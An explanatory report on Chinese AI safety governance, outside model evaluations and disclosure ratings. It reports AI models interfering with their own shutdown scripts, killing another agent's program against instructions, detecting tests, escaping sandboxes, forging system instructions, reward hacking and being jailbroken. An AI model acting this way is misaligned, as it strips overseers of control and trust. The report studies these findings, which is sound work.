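Several Chinese scholars want rules that deal with open weights directly. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Companies would only have to file basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology that affects national security would normally stay closed.

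Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of model weights that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. The second part would be very broad, because almost any good coding model can find some flaws.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University would base the tiers on both a model's abilities and how far it could spread. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that this could change quickly. According to Concordia AI, they also found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track where the models go. They propose a permanent centre where companies, safety experts and regulators would do both together.

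None of these proposals was law when Cheung and Wang reviewed them in August, though a commentary account run by the state broadcaster had begun explaining the idea to a wide audience. An engineer at Z.ai argued against strict rules, telling them that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. The argument is weaker for criminals who rent computers or use smaller models, and it weakens further as models become cheaper to run.

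### Can the state replace independent oversight?

CAC inspectors can require a company to disclose what data it used to train a public chatbot, a right that a university group downloading the weights does not have. This difference in access gives some support to the view that state supervision makes independent oversight unnecessary. However, CNA reports that Beijing has not proposed placing monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has suggested.

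The state's legal powers are also less useful against severe risks than they appear. Suppose CAICT tested a new open model before release and found that novices could get working attack code from it in a third of their attempts. CAICT could refuse to certify it. The CAC could object to a chatbot based on the model, but its usual content tests might not cover the problem. The commerce ministry might be able to refuse an export licence under its final rules, but a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, modest training and no top-ten ranking would not need one. No published rule would clearly stop the company from uploading the weights, unless the model fell under one of the draft's outright bans.

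Officials might not need a formal rule to block a dangerous release. Few Chinese companies would ignore a warning from the CAC, and the commerce ministry's talks show that the government can call developers in when it wants to. But this pressure depends on what officials want, and they have strong reasons to want open models to spread. Cheung and Wang explain that these models help Chinese chipmakers improve their products and win influence for Beijing in developing countries. The models also let the government and military run AI on classified data without relying on a foreign supplier. Unlike an independent tester, an official would have to set these benefits aside to block a dangerous release.

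According to Concordia AI, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit legal authority to suspend the development or use of AI that poses an extreme risk. He would attach strict conditions to this power to prevent abuse. Zhou considers the existing rules fragmented and unclear about who has authority, but he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

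## Dealings with safety institutes, advisers and independent testers

Beyond what regulators require, Chinese developers can choose whether to deal with outside safety bodies. Several do, and in autumn 2026 DeepSeek and Tencent had outsiders test their flagship models. But both chose private groups over official institutes, and DeepSeek's test came after the model was already available to the public. The closest known case of independent testing before a release is Tencent's Hy4, which two outside companies examined before Tencent published the weights. No leading Chinese developer appears to have announced a standing board of outside safety advisers.

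### Dialogues and forums

Attending a meeting commits a company to almost nothing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve slightly more commitment, because participants sign a joint statement. Leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have run these meetings since 2023, and the fourth took place in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, whose chief executive Brian Tse took part, the signatories warned that some AI systems already show the ability and inclination to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for frontier developers to give safety assurances and for verifiable global red lines on AI behaviour.

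Most of the Chinese signatories whom Concordia AI names were academics or former officials. The only one from a commercial developer is Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, though the list is not complete. StepFun had signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the AIIA's, so Zhu endorsed a stronger warning than his company had. But he signed as an individual, and his signature did not commit StepFun to anything. Singer and colleagues report that some Chinese business leaders had also signed a one-sentence declaration in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

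Concordia AI hosted its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Concordia named five speakers in the headline of its summary: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former White House science official Alondra Nelson, the UN's technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. None of them works for a commercial developer, although Zhou's state-backed laboratory builds models. Company staff may well have spoken on other panels or attended.

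Attendance is hard to count even when companies do come. At the 2025 conference, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and several universities held a workshop on early warning of an AI crisis. People from industry took part under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard without revealing who said it or who was there. People speak more freely under this rule, but it also prevents outsiders from crediting a company for attending.

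### CnAISDA

CnAISDA, which is meant to be China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, is a network of research institutions. Commercial developers are not among the members that Singer and colleagues describe, which include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and CCID, another research body under the industry ministry. CCID has little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

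The network is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. MIRI names three of CnAISDA's leaders: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet; and Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI. All three have warned publicly that very advanced AI could be deadly. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, also appears to be closely involved, although CnAISDA's website did not mention her in 2025. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but CnAISDA held its launch event that February alongside the AI summit in Paris.

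Domestic politics strongly influenced the network's form. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing to become China's safety institute, and some websites already used the title. The government avoided choosing among them by joining existing institutions in a network. This also let it take part in foreign discussions of severe risks without imposing new requirements on Chinese developers. Huo Fupeng, an official at the state planning agency, publicly confirmed the government's support for the network in July 2025.

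CnAISDA did not appear to be set up for testing when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, but several of its members ran tests. Some checked for answers that would harm China's national image, and others whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals.

There is little sign that CnAISDA has since become a tester. Its most prominent activity after the launch was the safety plenary of July 2025. In 2026 TC260 set up its own working group on AI safety, CAICT continued to run the regular state tests, and DeepSeek and Tencent went to private companies for outside evaluations. If CnAISDA had built a testing programme, at least one of these organisations would probably have used it.

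CnAISDA may still affect developers indirectly. Singer and colleagues expected its influence to come through its members, who gained standing with the government as a result of its launch. They also thought it might eventually lead Beijing to build more capacity for monitoring severe risks. A foreign institute that wants to compare test methods with China today would probably do better to approach Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT directly.

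### A framework that companies can borrow

Outside experts have had a clearer effect on company policy through the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI released in July 2025. Concordia AI describes it as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. They wrote it for any developer to use. Under the framework, a company first identifies the dangers, then sets thresholds, tests its models against them, reduces the risks and decides who is responsible for each step.

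Besides red lines, the framework has early warning indicators, which show that a model is approaching a red line. For cyberattacks, a company might treat it as an early warning if a model can break into a simple practice network but not yet a well-defended one. The first version covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation. It also covered several ways of losing control: AI that does AI research unsupervised, deceives its developers, copies itself or colludes with other systems.

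Much of the thinking comes from Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law". Zhou wants a model's capability and safety to advance at the same pace, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. Huo, the planning official, praised the idea as a leading example of Chinese work on frontier safety. Shanghai AI Lab also applied the framework, testing 18 leading models against the warning indicators and red lines in a long technical report to which Concordia AI's staff contributed.

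The red lines that DeepSeek cites in its December policy come from version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews. DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the 2025 version, except that DeepSeek groups self-replication and self-improvement under loss of control.

DeepSeek did not need a formal adviser to do this, because anyone can cite a published framework. Publishing one is therefore useful with companies that would never let an outsider into their offices. But a company can adopt the framework's headings and leave out the demanding parts, and those who wrote it have no right to object.

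### Formal advice

Concordia AI has also signed formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. In September 2026 it worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models.

Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Concordia AI and Z.ai checked the risks of Z.ai's own models. That would make the work closer to testing than to the policy advice described by Báo Mới. Either would be a step forward for Z.ai, which had no published framework in June 2026, although it had replied to the Future of Life Institute's survey.

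The cooperation agreements are harder to judge because the accounts of them do not include the terms. MiniMax may be getting detailed advice on its tests, or may have agreed to little more than an annual seminar. Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot do not appear in these accounts.

Chinese developers appear to lack standing advisory boards, but they may consult professors or safety groups in private, and some advisers would insist on that. The named members of a public board with a fixed role can resign in protest, and outsiders can ask them whether the company listened. A company that consults experts only when it wants to can stop inviting the ones it finds difficult without the public noticing.

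### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI can do much of its testing without a developer's permission. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began in 2025, uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to track how far leading models could contribute to misuse or loss of control.

In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and announced three weeks later that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is worrying, but some of the increase could reflect changes in how Concordia AI measures risk. The trend will be clearer after several more reports that use the same method.

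A monitor of this kind gives developers a reason to care about their safety scores even if they never speak to the tester.

### The test that DeepSeek commissioned

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the August version of V4 Pro, its flagship model. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (Concordia AI, 2026), the two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment (Stan, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, 2026).

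Press accounts give different dates for the report. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026) puts its publication at the weekend and Stan on the Wednesday before, while Concordia AI's own page is dated Thursday, 26 November. The model's release date matters more. China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) appeared on 13 August, so users had the upgraded model for fifteen weeks before they could read the assessment. The findings could help DeepSeek with its next model and warn companies using this one, but they could not affect the decision to release it.

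Concordia AI tested the model in five areas, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Area | Main finding on the August version of V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Can help people find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biological risks | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may make some laboratory problems easier to solve |
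| Chemical risks | Knows a lot of chemistry, but less about hazardous compounds than the strongest model tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often, but clearly less often than rival models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long; sometimes prevents its own shutdown |

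In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models. Under the policy that DeepSeek published a week later, that would presumably put the model at L1 in every area, the level with the lightest conditions for release. Yet without guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of the relevant cases. DeepSeek bases its levels on a model's abilities, and this result mostly reflects the model's inclinations, so a model can behave badly in an important way and still face the lightest conditions.

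Besides reducing the interference with shutdown, the guardrails helped against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. When Concordia AI's testers attacked the model and adjusted their approach to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. For example, if a model scored 90 for safety in ordinary use and 35 under attack, guardrails that added 30 points would raise its score under attack to 65, still well below 90.

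Concordia AI warns that a less capable model can still be riskier to use, especially if a company downloads it and adds no filters.

Concordia AI used black-box testing, meaning that it worked through an API and saw only the model's answers. Even its tests without guardrails therefore probably understate what an attacker who retrained the model could do. Stan mentions that an earlier stress test by FAR.AI, an American research group, found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

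Another reason for caution is that the model often seemed to detect that Concordia AI was testing it, including in the shutdown test. This could have skewed the result in either direction. A model that detects a safety test may behave better than usual, in which case the true figure would be above 40 per cent. Or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and interfere with it more readily than it would in a real office. According to Báo Mới, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that November that other leading models, including some from Z.ai and Meta, showed the same awareness. Concordia AI checked its logs for the problem and asked readers to interpret the shutdown result carefully.

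### A second shutdown test

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran a separate shutdown test on another DeepSeek model. Its results are easy to confuse with Concordia AI's because the main figures are almost the same. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent, including whether it exceeds a user's instructions or evades oversight.

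| | Concordia AI's test | Fangcun AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, version of 13 August 2026 | V4.1 Flash, version of 17 October 2026 |
| Timing | Report published on 26 November | Tests run from 4 to 25 October |
| DeepSeek's part | Commissioned and paid for it, with no say over the findings | None; Fangcun AI used the public API |
| Interference with shutdown | 40% without guardrails | 39% after a warning that shutdown was imminent |
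| Lower figure | 12% with guardrails | 2% when told to allow shutdown |
| DeepSeek's response to reporters | None | None immediately |

The lower figures have different causes. Concordia AI added guardrails around the model, while Fangcun AI only told the model to allow the shutdown. The drop from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task and was not trying to survive at any cost. It mostly complied once it was told that the user wanted it to stop. Fangcun AI's researchers write that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

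This is partly reassuring because an operator can add such an instruction in a minute, but instructions did not always work. During a long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun AI had told it not to interfere with that program. Fangcun AI also found that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

Fangcun AI's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was careful not to present the results as an attack on DeepSeek. He said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that the company wanted to draw attention to problems that all large models share. The evaluation also found this model safer than earlier DeepSeek versions in several tests. Fangcun AI had no special access or funding from DeepSeek, so its work is good evidence that a small Chinese group can publicly criticise a leading Chinese model without the developer's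 permission.

### Tencent's Hy4

Tencent came closer to giving outsiders a role before release. It launched Hy4 online on 4 November 2026 and said it had limited the model's cyber training to defensive work and left out material on building hacking tools or breaking into systems. According to Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, at that point it cited only its own specialists, who had found no sign of increased cyber risk.

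Tencent also had two outside companies, Fangcun AI and the Israeli-American start-up Alice, assess the model. Stan writes that they tested Hy4 before its release, and Báo Mới specifies that this was before the weights were released.

Since the weights came out on 20 November, customers may have been using Hy4 online for up to sixteen days before the outside tests were complete. But if Alice had found a serious danger on 15 November, Tencent could still have kept the weights private, added filters to the online service or withdrawn the model.

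The testers' independence is less clear. The press accounts do not say whether they saw more than an ordinary customer could, how long they had, or whether Tencent could edit their findings. DeepSeek's terms with Concordia AI were more explicit on the last point. It would also help to know whether Tencent had decided in advance what result would make it withhold the weights, because without such a rule a company can bring in testers after deciding to release them.

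Tencent had reason to want outside help after it disclosed in October that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent's cloud business had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised tighter control over its agents' internet access.

No other leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have had a comparable test before release. Confidential tests would not appear in public records, and a company might not announce one that went badly. But a company that had passed a serious outside test before release would have good commercial reasons to publicise it, because its customers include banks and foreign companies. Most developers have announced no such test, which is moderate evidence that these tests are rare but not evidence that the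 developers' models are dangerous.

### Advising and testing the same companies

Concordia AI has overlapping roles. It wrote the framework that DeepSeek cites, has tested DeepSeek's models, sells advice on AI safety, has agreements with three developers and reports on Chinese companies in its newsletter.

A tester may be lenient with a client who might hire it again. DeepSeek could not change the report or reduce the fee, but it can give the next assessment to another tester or not order one. The report is fairly reassuring on this point, because a tester who mainly wanted to please DeepSeek would hardly have put the 40 per cent figure among its key findings or drawn attention to the model's weak protection against deliberate attacks. However, this is only one report, and its overall conclusion, that V4 Pro had become much safer, was favourable to DeepSeek.

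Comparisons between companies need more care, because a small choice, such as which benchmark to use or how many attempts to allow, could make one company look better than another. Concordia AI compared its client's model with those of Z.ai, which it had worked with two months earlier, and Moonshot, with which it has no reported agreement. It can reduce the risk of an unfair comparison by publishing its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, though it would have to keep some material on biology and cyberattacks private.

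Even if nobody is biased, an important danger could go unnoticed, because Concordia AI's framework, its assessment and DeepSeek's policy all divide the dangers in much the same way. If the framework omits one, the company might not manage it and the tester might not look for it. The best remedy is a second tester with different methods. Fangcun AI's long tasks, for example, showed the model interfering with another agent, which a benchmark of short questions would have missed.

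But Fangcun AI has similar conflicts. It tested DeepSeek's model without an invitation in October and worked with Tencent, one of DeepSeek's competitors, in November. Nothing suggests that this affected its results. Such overlaps will be hard to avoid while Chinese rules make it difficult to fund independent groups through donations, which leaves contracts with developers as one of the few ways to pay for the work.

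Concordia AI has some recognition outside China. In 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators need. The invitation does not authorise it to test models. If Europe sets firm rules on conflicts of interest, Chinese testers that want European work would have to meet them.

### American and British testers

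The American and British institutes have studied Chinese models, but neither is known to have had a Chinese developer's help or access to a Chinese model before its release. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek in 2025, and Stan points to another CAISI evaluation from May 2026. The British institute has estimated how far Chinese models trail in cyber skill.

A Chinese company has strong reasons to refuse to give CAISI an unreleased model. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also decides what advanced chips American companies may sell to China. DeepSeek, for example, would be showing its progress to the department that is trying to limit it. CAISI might also publish an unflattering comparison with American models, which DeepSeek's competitors could use to win customers.

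Chinese export rules could become another obstacle. Under the commerce ministry's October 2026 draft, a company might need a licence to send the weights of a very large unpublished model abroad. Access through an API would probably be easier, but it would limit testers to the black-box methods that Concordia AI used.

Singer and colleagues pointed in 2025 to obstacles in Washington, including doubts about CAISI's future and an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its dangers, and to hawkish attitudes in both countries. If CAISI helped a Chinese developer find and fix a flaw before release, American critics could say that the government was improving a competitor's product.

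The US and Chinese governments have discussed a more modest arrangement, in which they would share methods for evaluating advanced models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they would do this, but neither side mentioned it in its statements after the summit, dnoticias.pt reports. Beijing had earlier shown interest in something similar. The action plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference proposed shared platforms for safety tests, with countries recognising each other's results, though Concordia AI could not identify any body responsible for carrying it out.

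Sharing methods would be easier than sharing models, because neither government would have to reveal what its companies were about to release. Chinese and American laboratories could each run the same shutdown test on their own country's models and compare the results. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would be harder to share, since a good set of questions also shows what a weapon-maker needs to know.

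Private testers face fewer of these obstacles. Tencent was willing to let Alice, a partly American company, assess its flagship model in the same month that the two governments left the subject out of their summit statements. Alice does not control chip exports, and Tencent could choose Alice as its tester, negotiate the terms and end the relationship at any time. These are good reasons for Tencent to prefer Alice to CAISI, but they also make Alice a weaker check than a government institute could be.

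## Published safety tests and outside ratings

Few of the hospitals, banks and software companies that use a Chinese model will pay to have it tested first, so they depend mainly on what the developer publishes. In 2026, two organisations tried to establish how much Chinese developers publish. SemiAnalysis counted the safety results that nine Chinese companies had published for each model. The Future of Life Institute graded three of those companies alongside six Western ones.

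### SemiAnalysis's count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), 741 were product models and 116 were research models. SemiAnalysis noted each model's release date and licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results.

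A result counted only if it concerned a named model and included a number or a substantive finding. It could be about harmful or toxic output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, so a single privacy score would qualify even if the company had never tested whether the model could help with a cyberattack. A company got no credit for saying it had trained a model to be safe, or for mentioning an evaluation without reporting its outcome.

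| Releases | Number | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| With a published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| – available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| – published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| – timing not stated | 6 | 0.7% |
| With no safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |

The developers of the thirteen releases in neither group may have written about safety too vaguely to count, or published results that SemiAnalysis could not match to an exact version. These releases are too few to change the overall result.

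Results published after launch came a median of 42 days late, and the slowest took 349 days, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026). Thousands of people may have copied an open model by then. Of the nine launch documents, only four described how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, and only three included tests of cyber or biological capabilities. Z.ai came closest to a proper assessment of these dangers, with GLM-5.3.

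### Flagships and small variants

SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's safety test as covering its smaller versions. A company that released a flagship and seven smaller versions, but published a safety test of only the flagship, would therefore have a disclosure rate of 12.5 per cent. A company that released a single model with the same test would get 100 per cent, although both had been equally open about their most dangerous model. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank the companies' safety.

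The strict rule makes sense because a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the flagship, and a hospital with modest computers will probably install the smaller one. But the flagship matters most for severe risks, and a percentage based on 857 releases gives it no more weight than a minor research model.

The totals in press reports do not separate flagships from variants, so they give only an upper limit on the share of flagships with results. Nine results at launch is an average of one per company over more than five years, and DeepSeek alone released V3, R1, V3.2 and V4 between the end of 2024 and April 2026. If each company had released six flagships, a hypothetical number, at most 17 per cent of them would have had a result at launch and at most 57 per cent would have one by now. The second figure would be far less alarming than 3.6 per cent, but it assumes that all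 31 results were for flagships, which is unlikely.

Published safety tests are rare even for recent models. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93 per cent of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer and became common only from late 2024. The early years also reduce the overall average, because few developers anywhere published safety tests in 2021.

The Indian Express points out that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some major launches, but they also release small variants, which would lower their percentages under the same rule. The 3.6 per cent figure is good evidence that buyers of Chinese models usually have no safety result to read, but it does not show how much better off buyers of American models are.

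### What the technical papers contain

Chinese developers sometimes disclose a model's dangerous behaviour in the paper describing how they built it. Much of this behaviour is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in an unintended way without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might search the internet for the answers to its test. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking was an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal.

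Colville compared the companies' 2026 papers and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek reported that a model got to the code-sharing site GitHub by other routes after being denied access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai also reported agents that used the network access in their test environments to look for answers outside those environments. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems during training but did not mention the model's tendency to leave the sandbox to look for answers.

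MiniMax was the least open of the companies Colville examined. It wrote candidly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots, but not about whether its models had tried to escape a sandbox.

In a September paper, Alibaba's AI business group tested its own Qwen3.8 alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and American models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 showed the strongest tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox, though Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts succeeded, so the paper is evidence of the models' tendencies but not of their ability to escape.

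These admissions are more informative than a general promise of safety, and some are credible because they embarrass the company. But each company chose what to include. None of the papers Colville read reported a model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or causing a security incident at another company. Such incidents may never have happened, but their absence from the papers is weak evidence of that, because companies don't have to report them there.

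### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than individual releases, which avoids the problem of small variants. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. Grades range from 0 points for an F to 4.0 for an A.

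| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
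| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind came second and third, each with a C. Z.ai scored a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, a difference too small to be meaningful in an average of personal judgements.

SemiAnalysis left out a comparison with American companies, and the risk assessment grades come closest to providing one. They cover tests of a company's current flagship models, including how hard testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities and whether independent experts had access before release. They also cover controlled trials of how much a model helps people do harm. All three Chinese companies failed, and every American company, including xAI, did better. The gap in published testing between Chinese and American companies therefore seems real, at least for flagship models.

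Z.ai and Alibaba did much better on current harms, with higher grades than Meta, xAI and Mistral. This grade covered models' scores on several outside safety benchmarks, along with matters such as privacy, watermarks and military use. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected. Outsiders can run such benchmarks whether or not the developer publishes anything, so the contrast suggests the companies' very low overall scores partly reflect how little they disclose.

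The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, which makes it hard to distinguish a secretive company from one that does little on safety. It also cannot verify what companies claim about themselves.

Some indicators also suit Western companies better. When grading information sharing, reviewers considered whether a company had signed the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice, and whether it had reported to a G7 scheme. No indicator covers the AIIA's commitments. The institute tried to compensate by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese law in each area. This may be why Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for safety frameworks even though neither had published one. The institute writes in its advice to both companies that their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment.

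### Who answered the survey

On 20 April 2026 the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey about practices they rarely describe in public, such as outside testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. The survey asked whether outside evaluators had financial or governance ties to the company or depended on it for business. The answers would help in judging arrangements such as DeepSeek's with Concordia AI.

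Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The reviewers called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and said it had some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and handling threats from models it uses internally. They still gave it an F for governance because it had no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers.

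Alibaba did not answer the survey and scored a hundredth of a point lower. The reviewers credited it with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions, and with doing safety work in both the Qwen team and the company's security team. Its score suggests that a company with reasonable public documents loses little by ignoring the survey, and so has little reason to reply next time.

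All three Chinese companies failed on existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best American companies got a D+. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the institute noted that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Seven months later, the reviewers still gave Z.ai an F.

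DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F between the two editions and Z.ai's from D to D-, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel, so the lower grades do not necessarily mean that DeepSeek and Z.ai became less careful.

### What has changed since the ratings

The index lists DeepSeek as having no safety framework, which is out of date because the company published a risk policy in December 2026. The policy would probably have a modest effect on its grade. Safety frameworks make up one sixth of the overall score, so even a C in that area would raise DeepSeek's total by at most a third of a point, from 0.47 to about 0.80, slightly behind Alibaba and Z.ai. To rise further, DeepSeek would need better grades in other areas, for example by publishing its test results.

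The policy would not change SemiAnalysis's count, which excludes promises to test. Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro is a result for a named model, but it appeared 105 days after the model's release, much later than the median for late results. Tencent's system card for Hy4 is also a real disclosure.

Neither would much change a percentage that goes back to 2021. If SemiAnalysis added these two models and counted both as disclosed, its figure would rise from 3.6 to 3.8 per cent. Counting each year's flagships separately would show a change in behaviour much sooner.

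### Stanford's transparency index

Researchers at Stanford University look at a much wider range of disclosures, including what data a company used, how it obtained the data and what it paid the people who prepared it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the index published in December 2025, gives DeepSeek one point for each indicator it satisfies. DeepSeek satisfied four of the first fifteen indicators, which are all about training data.

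DeepSeek got those points for explaining the source and purpose of its synthetic data (text written by other models) and for describing in general terms how and why it filters data. Although it releases its models' weights, it did not earn points for naming its largest public data sources or the program that collects web pages for it. Someone had asked for the program's name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and received no reply.

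This measures disclosure, so a company could get full marks on those fifteen indicators without ever testing whether its model was dangerous. It could also lose points for keeping a data supplier's name confidential, which harms nobody. But some facts about training data do matter for safety. DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement. The list does not include instructions for hacking or making pathogens, and removing such material from the training data is one of the more durable ways to make an open model less dangerous.

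### Tests that nobody published

Defenders of Chinese developers can object that all these measures miss tests that companies run but don't publish. The best-known example is an internal evaluation that the South China Morning Post attributed to DeepSeek in 2025. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, reports that the evaluation concerned risks to public safety and social stability. Its scope and timing are unknown.

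If the report is right, DeepSeek was already doing some safety testing despite its poor score for disclosure. But "social stability" can mean anything from panic after a cyberattack to political criticism of the government, so the description does not show which dangers DeepSeek tested for.

DeepSeek has also described its safety work in a document on its website, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. DeepSeek writes that it has internal systems for managing risk, assesses the safety of its models and uses red-teaming, but it gives no results and does not say which models it tested. The misuse risks it lists are privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It does not list cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control, which are central to its December 2026 policy.

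DeepSeek has sometimes published results that make it look bad. Lingua Sinica found a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that one of its models was up to three times as easy to jailbreak as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek wrote that a "risk control system" had solved the problem, but the China Media Project's researchers got instructions for making weapons through the company's website, where that system was presumably running. Outsiders could question the claim only because DeepSeek had published it.

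The objection is therefore correct about what SemiAnalysis and the Future of Life Institute can prove, but it gives buyers no reason for confidence. DeepSeek's private tests may have led it to fix serious faults, or they may have been a few days' work on an old model.

### Why companies keep results private

Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit organisation in Singapore, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. But a Chinese company that describes its model as risky may have trouble with regulators and investors. Chang and Hsiao add that experts think Chinese companies stay quiet to avoid damaging confidence in the market.

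Her explanation is plausible for the years before 2026, but the pressure cannot be overwhelming, since Tencent and DeepSeek both accepted public scrutiny of their flagship models in autumn 2026. This may be easier for large or famous companies than for a start-up looking for its next investor.

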